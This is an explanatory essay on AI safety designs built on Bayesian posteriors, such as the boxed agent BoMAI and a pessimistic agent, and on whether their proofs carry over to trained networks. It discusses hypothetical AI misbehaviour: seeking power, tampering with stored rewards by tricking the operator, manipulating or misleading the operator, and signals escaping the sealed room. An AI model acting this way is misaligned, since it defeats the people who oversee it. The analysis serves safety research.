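# AI safety proposals that rely on a Bayesian posterior, and whether they survive approximation by neural networks

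## Background: posteriors, mixtures and single models

Some AI safety proposals, most of them from 2019 or later, come with mathematical proofs. The proofs cover agents that stop pursuing influence outside their task, agents that plan for the worst world they consider plausible, imitators that call in a human when their hypotheses disagree, and guardrails that block an action whose probability of harm is too high. All of these designs assume a Bayesian system, which keeps many hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a weight, and revises the weights as observations come in.

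The AI systems that companies build are neural networks, and training a network produces a single function, not a weighted collection of hypotheses. So it is an open question how much of each proof still holds when a trained network replaces the collection. The answer depends on a small amount of probability theory, most of it much older than the proposals.

### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

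A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise. Given everything observed so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Researchers also use the terms "theory", "world model" and "environment", and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats such terms as names for one concept. Its simplest examples are a fair coin, which gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before, and a deck of cards in a fixed order, which gives the next card a probability of 1. "All ravens are black" is not a complete hypothesis, because it is true under many different accounts of the world, which assign different probabilities to the same data.

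Each hypothesis h starts with a prior w(h), the weight it has before any data. The priors are positive and sum to one. Once data arrive, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the weight after the data:

w(h | data) = w(h) × P(data | h) ÷ Σ w(g) × P(data | g)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis g in the class. A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the data a higher probability than the class did on average, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next observation.

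A mixture prediction combines the predictions of all the hypotheses by averaging them with the posterior weights. Every term in the average is zero or more, so the mixture's probability for an event is at least any one hypothesis's probability for that event multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter call this property dominance, and the classical convergence proofs start from it.

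The alternative to a mixture is a single model, or point hypothesis. The usual choice is the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* describes MAP as a common approximation when computing the mixture is infeasible.

The proofs also need the true hypothesis to be in the class with a prior above zero. This assumption, called realizability, cannot simply be dropped, because Bayes' rule multiplies weights, and a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) list it as their first assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and concede that it is infeasible in many real contexts.

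### The universal prior, and what a trained network is by contrast

Realizability is easier to believe when the hypothesis class is enormous. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed using essentially all computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program, weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program gets about one millionth.

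Rathmanner and Hutter motivate the formula by counting. They give every program of exactly L bits the same weight, 2^−L. If a program needs only k of those bits, the remaining L − k can be anything, so there are 2^(L−k) versions of it, with a total weight of 2^−k. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, even though all the L-bit programs started with equal weight. Every program keeps some weight, so realizability holds if the true probabilities are computable, which seems a mild assumption given known physics.

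However, no computer can evaluate this mixture. A program can approach its value from below, but there is no way to compute how much error remains. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge, so using an approximation gives up part of what made the universal prior attractive. Cohen and colleagues mention a more modest class, the programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable. The universal prior is best treated as an ideal for judging systems that people can build.

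Training a neural network instead produces a single function. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the training data, and engineers then deploy the result. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter describe training with a complexity penalty as, in effect, a search for the MAP hypothesis within some class, after which "only this model is used for prediction". Their description is also an idealisation, since it predates today's large networks, whose optimisers may stop well short of any maximum.

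The network may still output probabilities, but these are not a posterior. A single hypothesis can also output probabilities. The fair-coin hypothesis, for example, gives heads a 0.5 chance. The safety proofs rely on uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, which is what a posterior represents.

### A worked example with three theories

In an invented example, a controller in a chemical plant has to decide whether to open a valve, and it has three theories about the pipe behind the valve. Under theory A the pipe is empty, under theory B it holds pressure and its seal is sound, and under theory C it holds pressure and its seal has cracked. The controller checks a gauge, which shows zero. An empty pipe produces that reading with probability 0.9, and a pressurised pipe with probability 0.1, because gauges sometimes stick.

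| Theory | Prior | Probability of the reading | Posterior | Probability of harm if the valve opens | Contribution to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty pipe | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: pressure, sound seal | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C: pressure, cracked seal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |

The posterior column is calculated with Bayes' rule. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.45, 0.045 and 0.005. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

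Now suppose the plant forbids any action whose probability of harm exceeds 0.05. Under the most probable theory, A, the probability that opening the valve causes harm is 0.001, so the valve opens. Under the mixture it is 0.0117, the sum of the last column, so the valve still opens. Under the most cautious theory, C, it is 0.90, and only a rule that applies the limit to C's estimate blocks the action.

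The posterior is the same in all three cases, but the controller uses it differently in each. Averaging estimates how often harm would follow decisions like this one if the weights are right, which is about 12 times in a thousand. Taking the worst case gives a ceiling on the risk that holds whichever of the three theories is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. That member can lose a vote, but if the committee adopts the highest harm estimate among its members, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

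In the example, this caution keeps the valve shut even though the controller's posterior gives a 0.99 probability of staying within the limit. The problem is worse in a very large class, because some bizarre program predicts disaster for almost any action, and a controller that guarded against every such prediction would never do anything. A usable worst-case rule therefore needs a cut-off, so that it considers only hypotheses with enough posterior weight. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes theory C, which leaves B's 0.02 as the worst estimate and lets the controller open the valve, whereas a cut-off of 0.005 keeps theory C and the valve stays shut.

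So the designer has to know how little weight the true theory might have at the moment of decision.

### A floor under the weight of the truth

Suppose theory C is true. Before the controller reads the gauge, C has weight 0.05, so the inverse of its weight is 20. With probability 0.1, the gauge sticks at zero, C's weight drops to 0.01 and the inverse rises to 100. With probability 0.9, the gauge shows pressure, Bayes' rule raises C's weight to 0.09 and the inverse falls to about 11.1. The average inverse after the reading is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 11.1, which comes to 20, the same as before the reading.

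This is no accident of the numbers. Let p(z) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the mixture's probability for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the truth by p(z)/m(z), so it multiplies the inverse weight by m(z)/p(z). If the truth generates the data, z turns up with probability p(z), and the expected multiplier is

Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

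The p(z) cancels, leaving a sum of the mixture's probabilities, which cannot exceed one. The sum can be less than one because it leaves out observations that are impossible under the truth. So the inverse weight never rises in expectation. Probability theorists call a process with this property a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues prove the lemma in this form for their guardrail. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives nearly the same three-line proof for the posterior odds against a true model, in a purely statistical setting.

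The second step is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) summarises it as showing that a supermartingale with a lower bound has only a small probability of reaching a large threshold. If the supermartingale starts at W₀ and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches a level u is at most W₀/u. Bengio and colleagues explain why with a share price. If holding the share never makes money on average, the probability that its price ever rises tenfold is at most one in ten. Otherwise a trader could buy at the start, sell if the price reached ten times that level, and make a profit on average.

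Here the process starts at 1/prior. Choose the threshold 1/(δ × prior), where δ is whatever failure probability the designer will tolerate. The ratio of start to threshold is δ, which gives the result that most of the later proofs use:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ × its prior.

Theory C has a prior of 0.05, so with δ = 0.1 the floor is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If C is true, the inverse of its posterior starts at 1/0.05 = 20 and has at most a 20/200 chance of ever reaching 1/0.005 = 200. A cut-off at 0.005 then keeps C in the plausible set for as long as the controller runs, with probability at least 0.9.

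The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the designer need not allow another δ of failure probability for each decision. It also doesn't assume that observations are independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Statisticians use the same guarantee to test hypotheses while data are still arriving, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives Ville's inequality a central place in building these sequential tests. Bengio and colleagues show a stronger result, that the weight of the truth tends to one, when the observations are independent draws and no two hypotheses are identical.

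In general the floor cannot be raised. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses, where the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under the other. The two make identical predictions about every later observation. With the numbers from above, a prior of 0.05 on the true hypothesis and δ = 0.1, the first observation has a one in ten chance of being a 1. If it is, the weight on the true hypothesis falls to about 0.0052, and no later observation can change it.

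The floor also scales with the prior, which becomes a problem with the universal prior. At most 200 hypotheses can each have a weight of 0.005 or more, since the weights sum to one, and consulting 200 hypotheses is manageable. But if the truth is a 100-bit program, its prior is around 10^−30 and the floor is around 10^−31. A cut-off that low could admit some 10^31 hypotheses. The theorem still holds, but nobody could run the check. The designer also does not know which hypothesis is true, and so has to guess its prior before choosing a cut-off.

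### Why a point hypothesis lacks this protection

A controller that keeps only its most probable theory keeps A. If C is true, the controller opens the valve because it estimates the probability of harm at 0.001, when the real probability is 0.90. The lemma doesn't prevent this, because it gives a lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight but doesn't determine its rank. A true hypothesis with a weight of 0.005 may have well over a hundred rivals with higher weights.

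If a designer reruns the selection after every observation, the predictions eventually converge on the truth, but this can take a very long time. Under realizability, the mixture's total expected squared prediction error over all time is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true model. Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 1/w + ln(1/w) for one version of MAP prediction. When w is 0.05, the bounds are about 3 for the mixture and 23 for the single model. When w is one millionth, they are about 14 and one million.

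An example from Poland and Hutter shows that the gap is real and does not come from a loose proof. They give a class of N hypotheses with equal priors. The true one predicts an endless run of ones, and each of the others predicts ones up to its own switching point and zeros from there on. Each observation eliminates exactly one false hypothesis, and the survivors stay tied. The version of MAP prediction they analyse here picks the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol. With N = 1000, it gives a zero a probability of one half for 999 steps in a row, for a total error of about 500. A system that commits to one survivor at each step is wrong all 999 times if it always picks the one about to switch. The mixture spreads its weight over the survivors, so it gives the next zero only a small probability until near the end, and its total error stays below 1.3.

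Such cases are not typical of everyday statistics. Poland and Hutter note that for smoothly parameterised models, with a sensible prior and further assumptions such as independent data, the single best model predicts about as well as the mixture. For safety, the more serious problem with using a single model is the lack of warning. While the wrong hypothesis leads, the system holds no rival hypothesis that disagrees with it, so it has no grounds for blocking the action or asking a human.

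This problem is worse for a trained network. Its optimiser does not multiply weights by p(z)/m(z), so nothing inside the network corresponds to the weight of the truth, and the supermartingale argument does not apply. One could instead train a network to reproduce the mixture's predictions, and it might do so very well. In the plant example, it would then output 0.0117, which is the correct average but is under the limit, so the valve would open. The output would not include the 0.90 that would have kept the valve shut.

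## 2019–2021: an agent proved to become unambitious

The earliest of these designs is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It uses its full posterior only to decide when to hand control to a human. For everything else, it picks the most probable world model and plans as if that model were true. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved that, under two assumptions, BoMAI very probably ends up with no reason to influence anything outside the room it runs in. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) is the fuller journal version.

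### A room that removes the motive for power

A reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward and learns which actions raise it. If the reward depends on which computer key a person presses, a capable enough learner will work this out, and its best plan may then be to take control of the key. This is an example of Stephen Omohundro's 2008 instrumental convergence thesis, which Cohen and colleagues summarise as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. They argue that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with a hypothesis for every computable world, would eventually seek power in this way.

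BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator comes in and starts it.

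BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. A plan to gain power outside the room cannot increase that reward, because by the time anyone could carry it out, the operator has left the room and the episode's rewards are already fixed. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if affecting the outside world in any particular way would not help it earn reward in the current episode. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, including over the operator.

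BoMAI is a counterexample to the general form of the thesis, because it is a highly capable agent with a goal, but power over the world does not help it achieve that goal. It does not weaken the thesis for agents in the usual arrangement, where influence over the world can change the reward.

### When BoMAI plans and when it asks

A second human, the mentor, sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions. BoMAI keeps one posterior over world models and another over the policies (rules for choosing actions) that the mentor might be following. At the start of each episode it does the following:

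1. It works out how much it expects to learn if the mentor runs the episode. For each way the episode could go, it measures how far its posteriors would move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. It then averages these amounts using the mixture's probabilities.
2. It multiplies this expected information gain by a constant, η, and caps the result at 1. That is the probability that the mentor gets the episode.
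3. If the mentor gets the episode, the mentor chooses every action in it.
4. Otherwise BoMAI finds the world model with the largest posterior weight and follows the policy that would earn the most reward in that model.

The first step uses the whole posterior, while the fourth uses a single hypothesis. The rival models affect behaviour only by raising the expected information gain, which raises the chance that the mentor takes over. Because that chance depends on how much there is to learn rather than on how much harm a plan might do, a rival model with a weight of 0.01 has no extra influence when it predicts a disaster.

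The agent deliberately plans with only its top model, so a hypothesis in second place has no influence. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) argued that if an agent planned with a mixture of models, a group of hostile hypotheses holding even a fiftieth of the posterior might be able to steer it. Cohen also explained that a human does the exploring because an agent that explored thoroughly by itself would have to try killing everyone, to rule out that this was a strange way of earning reward.

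### The theorems about reward

Every result assumes realizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The priors must also have finite entropy, so the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. To satisfy realizability, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent "not remotely tractable".

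The limited exploration theorem concerns p, the probability that the mentor gets a given episode. Summed over all episodes, the expected value of p² is at most

η × entropy of the prior ÷ (prior of the true mentor policy × prior of the true world).

The proof relies on the agent's initial uncertainty, its entropy, being finite, which limits the total amount it can expect to learn. In each episode, the agent expects to learn at least p times the information gain from exploring. Since p is at most η times that gain, the agent expects to learn at least p²/η per episode, and the sum of these amounts cannot exceed the entropy. The two priors appear in the denominator because the proof
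converts a bound on what the mixture expects into a bound on what happens in the true world.

With 20 equally weighted world models, 20 equally weighted mentor policies and η = 1, the bound is about 2,400, so there should be at most about 9,600 episodes in which BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability of at least a half. If each prior is around 10^−30, as for a 100-bit program, the bound exceeds 10^60, which gives no practical assurance. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the calls ever stop. The sum of the probabilities can be infinite even when the sum of their squares is finite, so BoMAI may keep calling the mentor forever, at a falling rate.

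Two further theorems show that, in the limit, the most probable model correctly predicts what happens when BoMAI follows its own plans and what would happen if the mentor were in charge. The first follows from Hutter's earlier theorem that the most probable hypothesis converges to the truth on the data the agent actually sees. The second is harder to prove because BoMAI sees less and less of the mentor's behaviour, and its proof requires the full posterior. The proof starts from a lower bound on the true model's posterior weight, which Cohen and colleagues derive with the same supermartingale argument as the later guardrail work. Given this bound, if the most probable model kept disagreeing with the true model about the mentor's episodes, watching the mentor would shift the posterior, so neither the expected information gain nor the exploration probability could vanish. But the limited exploration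 theorem shows that the exploration probability does vanish, so the disagreement must vanish too.

The link between BoMAI's expected information gain and its model's error is extremely loose. Suppose the true model's weight never falls below 0.005, and the leading model is off by 0.1 in the probability it gives to some course of events. The proof then guarantees an expected information gain of only about 1.6 × 10^−11, so BoMAI could almost stop asking for help long before its model was right. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent cannot calculate the factor that connects its expected information gain to its error.

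Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's. BoMAI picks the plan with the highest expected reward under its model. The model is accurate about that plan and about the mentor's behaviour, so the plan does at least as well as the mentor in reality. They call this human-level intelligence and speculate that BoMAI would be far better than any human, since people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations.

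### Two models that fit the same data

The room makes outside influence useless for the current episode, but BoMAI plans with a learned model, so it will be unambitious only if that model reflects this too.

An agent that predicts its rewards accurately could still plan to tamper with them. The rewards are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, where somebody could later change them. In the typed-reward model, the reward is whatever the operator typed, and in the stored-reward model, it is whatever the memory cell finally holds. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. But they lead to different plans, because under the stored-reward model the agent could gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that eventually overwrites the cell.

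Cohen and colleagues want BoMAI to plan with a benign model. They define a model as benign if its rewards match some real quantity under every possible sequence of actions, and that quantity does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The typed-reward model is benign by this definition, unlike the stored-reward model. Cohen and colleagues concede that making the definition fully precise would be an enormous project, but argue that it only needs to be possible in principle.

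Since the data cannot choose between the two models, the prior has to.

### A prior that charges for memory

Each of BoMAI's world models is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has two work tapes, one with ℓ cells and one with no length limit. During an episode, the machine reads actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use that tape freely but cannot produce output.

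A typed-reward model can wait until an episode ends to simulate the outside world, using the unlimited tape, because nothing outside affects the room until the door opens. A stored-reward model has to output its rewards before the episode ends, so it must first compute, on the short tape, what the operator will do after leaving and what will happen to the memory cell.

The prior multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell of the short tape. Suppose the typed-reward model needs 1,000 cells, the stored-reward model needs 1,010, and the two are otherwise alike. With β = 0.5, the typed-reward model starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the stored-reward model. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio at 1,024.

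To turn this into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues need the space requirements assumption. It says that any model that is accurate enough on the agent's actual course of action, but not benign, needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof then has three steps:

- With probability 1, the most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
- If β is small enough, the most probable model eventually needs no more memory than the true one, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. For example, if the truth has over 1,000 times the combined prior of all the models that need more memory, the chance that those models keep returning to first place for ever is below 1 in 1,000.
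- By the assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one is benign.

The probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models tends to 1 as β goes to 0. This result holds however the agent chooses its actions. If BoMAI stopped consulting the mentor, the safety theorem would still hold, although the theorem about matching the mentor's reward would not. The safety theorem requires BoMAI to identify the most probable model in the whole class exactly, but not to act on a mixture of models.

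In 2019 Cohen and colleagues specified only the prior's factor for the short tape. The 2021 version gives the full formula for the prior and proves that the prior's entropy is finite. It also counts a machine's internal states as memory, with each doubling of the number of states equivalent to one extra tape cell. Without that change, a model could have tracked the outside world in its internal states and avoided the penalty on memory.

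### How plausible is the assumption?

The intuition behind it is that tracking the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone. This is convincing for models like the stored-reward one. But the definition of benign also excludes models whose rewards match no recognisable quantity, which might include a compact approximation that predicts well along BoMAI's usual course and produces nonsense elsewhere. Such a model could plausibly need less memory than the true one, and the intuition about the outside world gives no reason to doubt this.

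Cohen and colleagues offer one piece of evidence, which they call preliminary. They used the public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, as it stood in September 2019. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of dimensions in its state.

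| Task | State dimensions | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The table is very weak support for the assumption. Width tends to rise with the number of dimensions, but the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of dimensions and a fourfold difference in width, so something else, probably difficulty, accounts for much of the pattern. The agents' programmers chose these widths, and the leaderboard doesn't show that narrower networks would have failed. Several of the networks also choose actions directly, whereas the assumption is about models that predict the environment. Cohen and colleagues say that a better test would compare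 one environment with a second that contains it, but they found no such data.

### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees that after some episode every model in use is benign, but it puts no bound on when that episode comes, so it doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes unambitious.

The memory penalty probably makes the wait longer. With β = 0.5, a model that needs one more cell than another starts with half the weight, so it must assign the data twice the probability the other does before their weights are equal. With β = 0.001, the factor is a thousand for each extra cell. The true model has to track a whole room with a person in it, so it starts with far less weight than many cruder models that need less memory. Lowering β makes eventual safety more certain, but it also lengthens the period in which BoMAI plans with crude models, which the safety theorem does not cover.

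Cohen and colleagues answer with an informal argument. BoMAI will soon learn from experience that opening the door early means no more reward, and the mentor can teach this repeatedly. They expect BoMAI to learn it well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. An agent that believes its reward stops when the door opens is already unambitious. The argument is reasonable, but it is a guess about the order in which an agent learns things, and Cohen and colleagues call it hand-waving.

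A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* went further and questioned whether the theorem needed a special prior. The post presented an earlier draft that penalised computation time instead of memory, but the objection also applies to the later version. The commenter argued that whenever BoMAI acts on the belief that tampering will increase its reward, the two models predict different outcomes, and the model that predicts wrongly loses weight. BoMAI can therefore act on such a false belief only finitely many times, whatever the prior. Cohen replied that such a proof would rely on trial and error with unsafe policies, and that he wanted a result that did not depend on dangerous behaviour. The commenter answered that this aim was stronger than anything the theorem established.

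The commenter seems to be right. The theorem as stated allows any finite number of ambitious episodes, and a single successful one could be a catastrophe. The memory penalty is still worth having because it can favour the typed-reward model before BoMAI has tried anything, but the theorem does not measure that benefit.

Cohen also considered having the mentor control a long series of episodes at the start. He thought this would deal with models like the stored-reward one, but that BoMAI's model might then be inaccurate in other ways for a while. He argued that during that time BoMAI would be dangerous only if it was confused, like a self-driving car.

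### Leaks, and the person in the room

BoMAI's lack of outside ambition depends on the room isolating it during an episode. If its actions can affect the outside world during the episode, and the outside world can affect the reward before the episode ends, then outside influence is useful, and a more accurate model only makes the planner more likely to plan for it. Cohen accepted this in the discussion, writing that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". Another commenter didn't trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent system, and thought the setup was safe mostly because manipulating the operator would be an easier route to full reward than escaping. Cohen disagreed and attributed the safety entirely to the room.

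In 2019 Cohen and colleagues sketched a room to this standard. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two concrete shells, with near-vacuums in between, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. They consider sound, light, particles and gravitational waves as ways for a signal to get out, and note that a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years. Their argument depends on this list of physical channels being complete. They judge the room affordable for a nation or a large company.

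Even a perfectly sealed room doesn't protect the operator. Wei Dai, one of the commenters who won a prize for their objections, pointed out that manipulating the operator's mind could be the best way to earn full reward, and that the operator might then carry a harmful, very persuasive idea outside. Cohen agreed that BoMAI offers no guarantee about what happens to the operator. He replied that BoMAI's objective doesn't favour ideas that do damage outside, so such a disaster would be a coincidence, and that designers could change the setup after each failure. Dai answered that repeated attempts also create more chances for catastrophic manipulation.

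BoMAI has a milder version of the same problem, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. If asked whether some symptoms need emergency treatment, it would have a reason to say no even when the true answer was yes, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the reward. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues added two variants to address this. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces the reward with a different goal. After a conversation with the agent, the operator states a probability for some future event, and the agent aims for that probability to score well once the outcome is known. It predicts the record of outcomes as something its actions cannot change, so it has no incentive to rig the outcomes. Neither variant comes with a theorem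 that its answers will be correct.

### Whether a trained network would pay for memory

BoMAI is difficult to approximate because of how it selects its model. The rest of the design seems easier, since BoMAI plans with a single model, which is what training produces, and neither the sealed room nor the episode-only reward needs a posterior.

The typed-reward and stored-reward models predict the same data equally well, so they have the same training loss. In BoMAI the prior breaks the tie. In a trained network the optimiser's tendencies would break it, and ordinary training has no obvious equivalent of β. A standard network has a fixed size and uses the same amount of memory for each prediction, so tracking the outside world takes no extra memory while there is spare capacity. Weight decay, a common training penalty, acts on the magnitude of the parameters rather than the memory used during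 an episode.

An engineer could try to build in the penalty by limiting how much information a network can carry from step to step within an episode. The limit would have to be large enough for an accurate model of the room but too small for a model of both the room and the relevant part of the outside world. Nobody knows whether such a limit exists for neural networks, or what it would be.

Cohen and colleagues leave this to later work, hoping that once general intelligence becomes tractable, engineers can incorporate the features that made BoMAI unambitious, with "proper analysis and justification". In the forum discussion, Cohen said that anyone who approximates part of the algorithm should check whether the safety result still holds. He considered the most plausible risk to be that the approximation introduces learned components that pursue their own goals.

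## 2020: an agent that plans for the worst plausible world

BoMAI plans with its leading world model, so it can carry out a plan even if another model predicts disaster. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that uses many world models and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. This agent acts in the world for one continuous lifetime, in which some mistakes are permanent, whereas BoMAI acts in episodes inside a sealed room.

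Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't need to define the event, or even to have thought of it.

### Choosing a policy

The value of a policy in a world model is the reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less:

value = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

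Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the discount factor γ. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value on the same scale. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β. These models form the plausible set.
2. For each possible policy, it finds the value in every model in the set and keeps the lowest. Cohen and Hutter call this the pessimistic value.
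3. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It decides whether to call the mentor. If it doesn't, it takes the action that its chosen policy recommends.

The pessimism parameter β lies between 0 and 1. Any model with a posterior weight of 1 − β or more is in the set, because the set's total weight must exceed β and the other models' weights sum to at most β. An agent with β = 0.95 consults every model that has at least 5% of the posterior. With β close to 0, it consults only the leading model, as BoMAI does. Raising β can only add models, so the pessimistic value of a policy falls or stays the same.

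### When the agent calls the mentor

Like BoMAI, the agent keeps a second posterior over the mentor's possible policies, which it updates only on actions that the mentor chose. To decide whether to call, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. It then compares three numbers:

- X is the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world model.
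- Y is the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy.
- Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent calls the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, where X is the mentor's expected reward under a randomly drawn model, Y is the agent's expected reward under the worst plausible model, and Z is a margin. Because Y uses the worst plausible model, the agent calls more often when the plausible models disagree about its plans.

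Y equals 0 when every policy earns nothing in at least one plausible model. Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards people actually give never fall below some small positive amount. Each reward then contradicts any model that predicted zero, and they prove that Y = 0 occurs only finitely often.

### Two actions and three models

This example uses the plant controller from the background section, with the same posterior weights and probabilities of harm (0.001, 0.02 and 0.90). Opening the valve earns a reward of 0.8 if it causes no harm and 0 if it does, while keeping it shut always earns 0.5. For simplicity, γ is 0, so only the next reward counts.

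| | Posterior | Value of opening | Value of keeping shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty pipe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B: pressure, sound seal | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| C: pressure, cracked seal | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Average over all three | | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Worst case with β = 0.95 (A and B) | | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Worst case with β = 0.99 (A, B and C) | | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A controller that maximises the average opens the valve, and so does a pessimistic one with β = 0.95. With β = 0.99, theories A and B have a combined weight of exactly 0.99, which does not exceed β, so the set must also include theory C. The worst case for opening the valve then drops to 0.08, and the controller keeps it shut.

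Now suppose the controller is sure that the mentor, an experienced engineer, would open the valve. With probability 0.90 it draws theory A, where the engineer's choice is worth 0.30 more than Y. Z is below 0.30 with probability 0.15. Theory B adds slightly to the chance of calling the engineer and theory C adds nothing, so the controller calls about 15% of the time and otherwise keeps the valve shut.

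If the engineer opens the valve and nothing bad happens, theory C's posterior falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, because that result had a probability of only 0.10 under theory C. The theory drops out of the plausible set, and from then on the controller opens the valve itself.

If theory C instead predicted zero reward whatever the controller did, both actions would have a worst case of 0. Y would then be 0, so the controller would always call the engineer.

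### Catching up with the mentor

The performance theorems assume realizability for both the world and the mentor's policy, and they hold for every β strictly between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent calls the mentor tends to 0.

The proof starts from a lemma that every model in the plausible set eventually predicts accurately what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour. This holds because, as data accumulate, a hypothesis either comes to agree with the truth about the future or loses its weight. The proof then supposes that the mentor's policy stays better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The true world and the true mentor policy keep some posterior weight, so the agent would keep drawing them and calling the mentor. Sometimes it would call for k steps in a row, and its models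 would come to predict where k steps of the mentor's behaviour lead. The agent would then match any advantage that shows up within k steps, so the remaining advantage must come later, where discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, everything more than 44 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of the total. Since k can be as large as one likes, the remaining advantage would eventually fall below any fixed margin, which contradicts the supposition.

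The theorem has two weaknesses. First, it compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already wrecked the plant, the mentor would also do badly from there, so the agent can match the mentor without having done well. Second, the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for agents in environments this general, and they note that the total reward lost while learning cannot be bounded there, because an environment may contain inescapable traps.

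### Why the agent respects precedent

In the safety theorem, an event E is any set of histories that end in an action. E happens when somebody takes an action that completes one of those histories. For example, "the agent opens the valve while the pressure is above 10 bar" is an event. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), gave a more ambitious example, the event that everyone is probably about to be dead.

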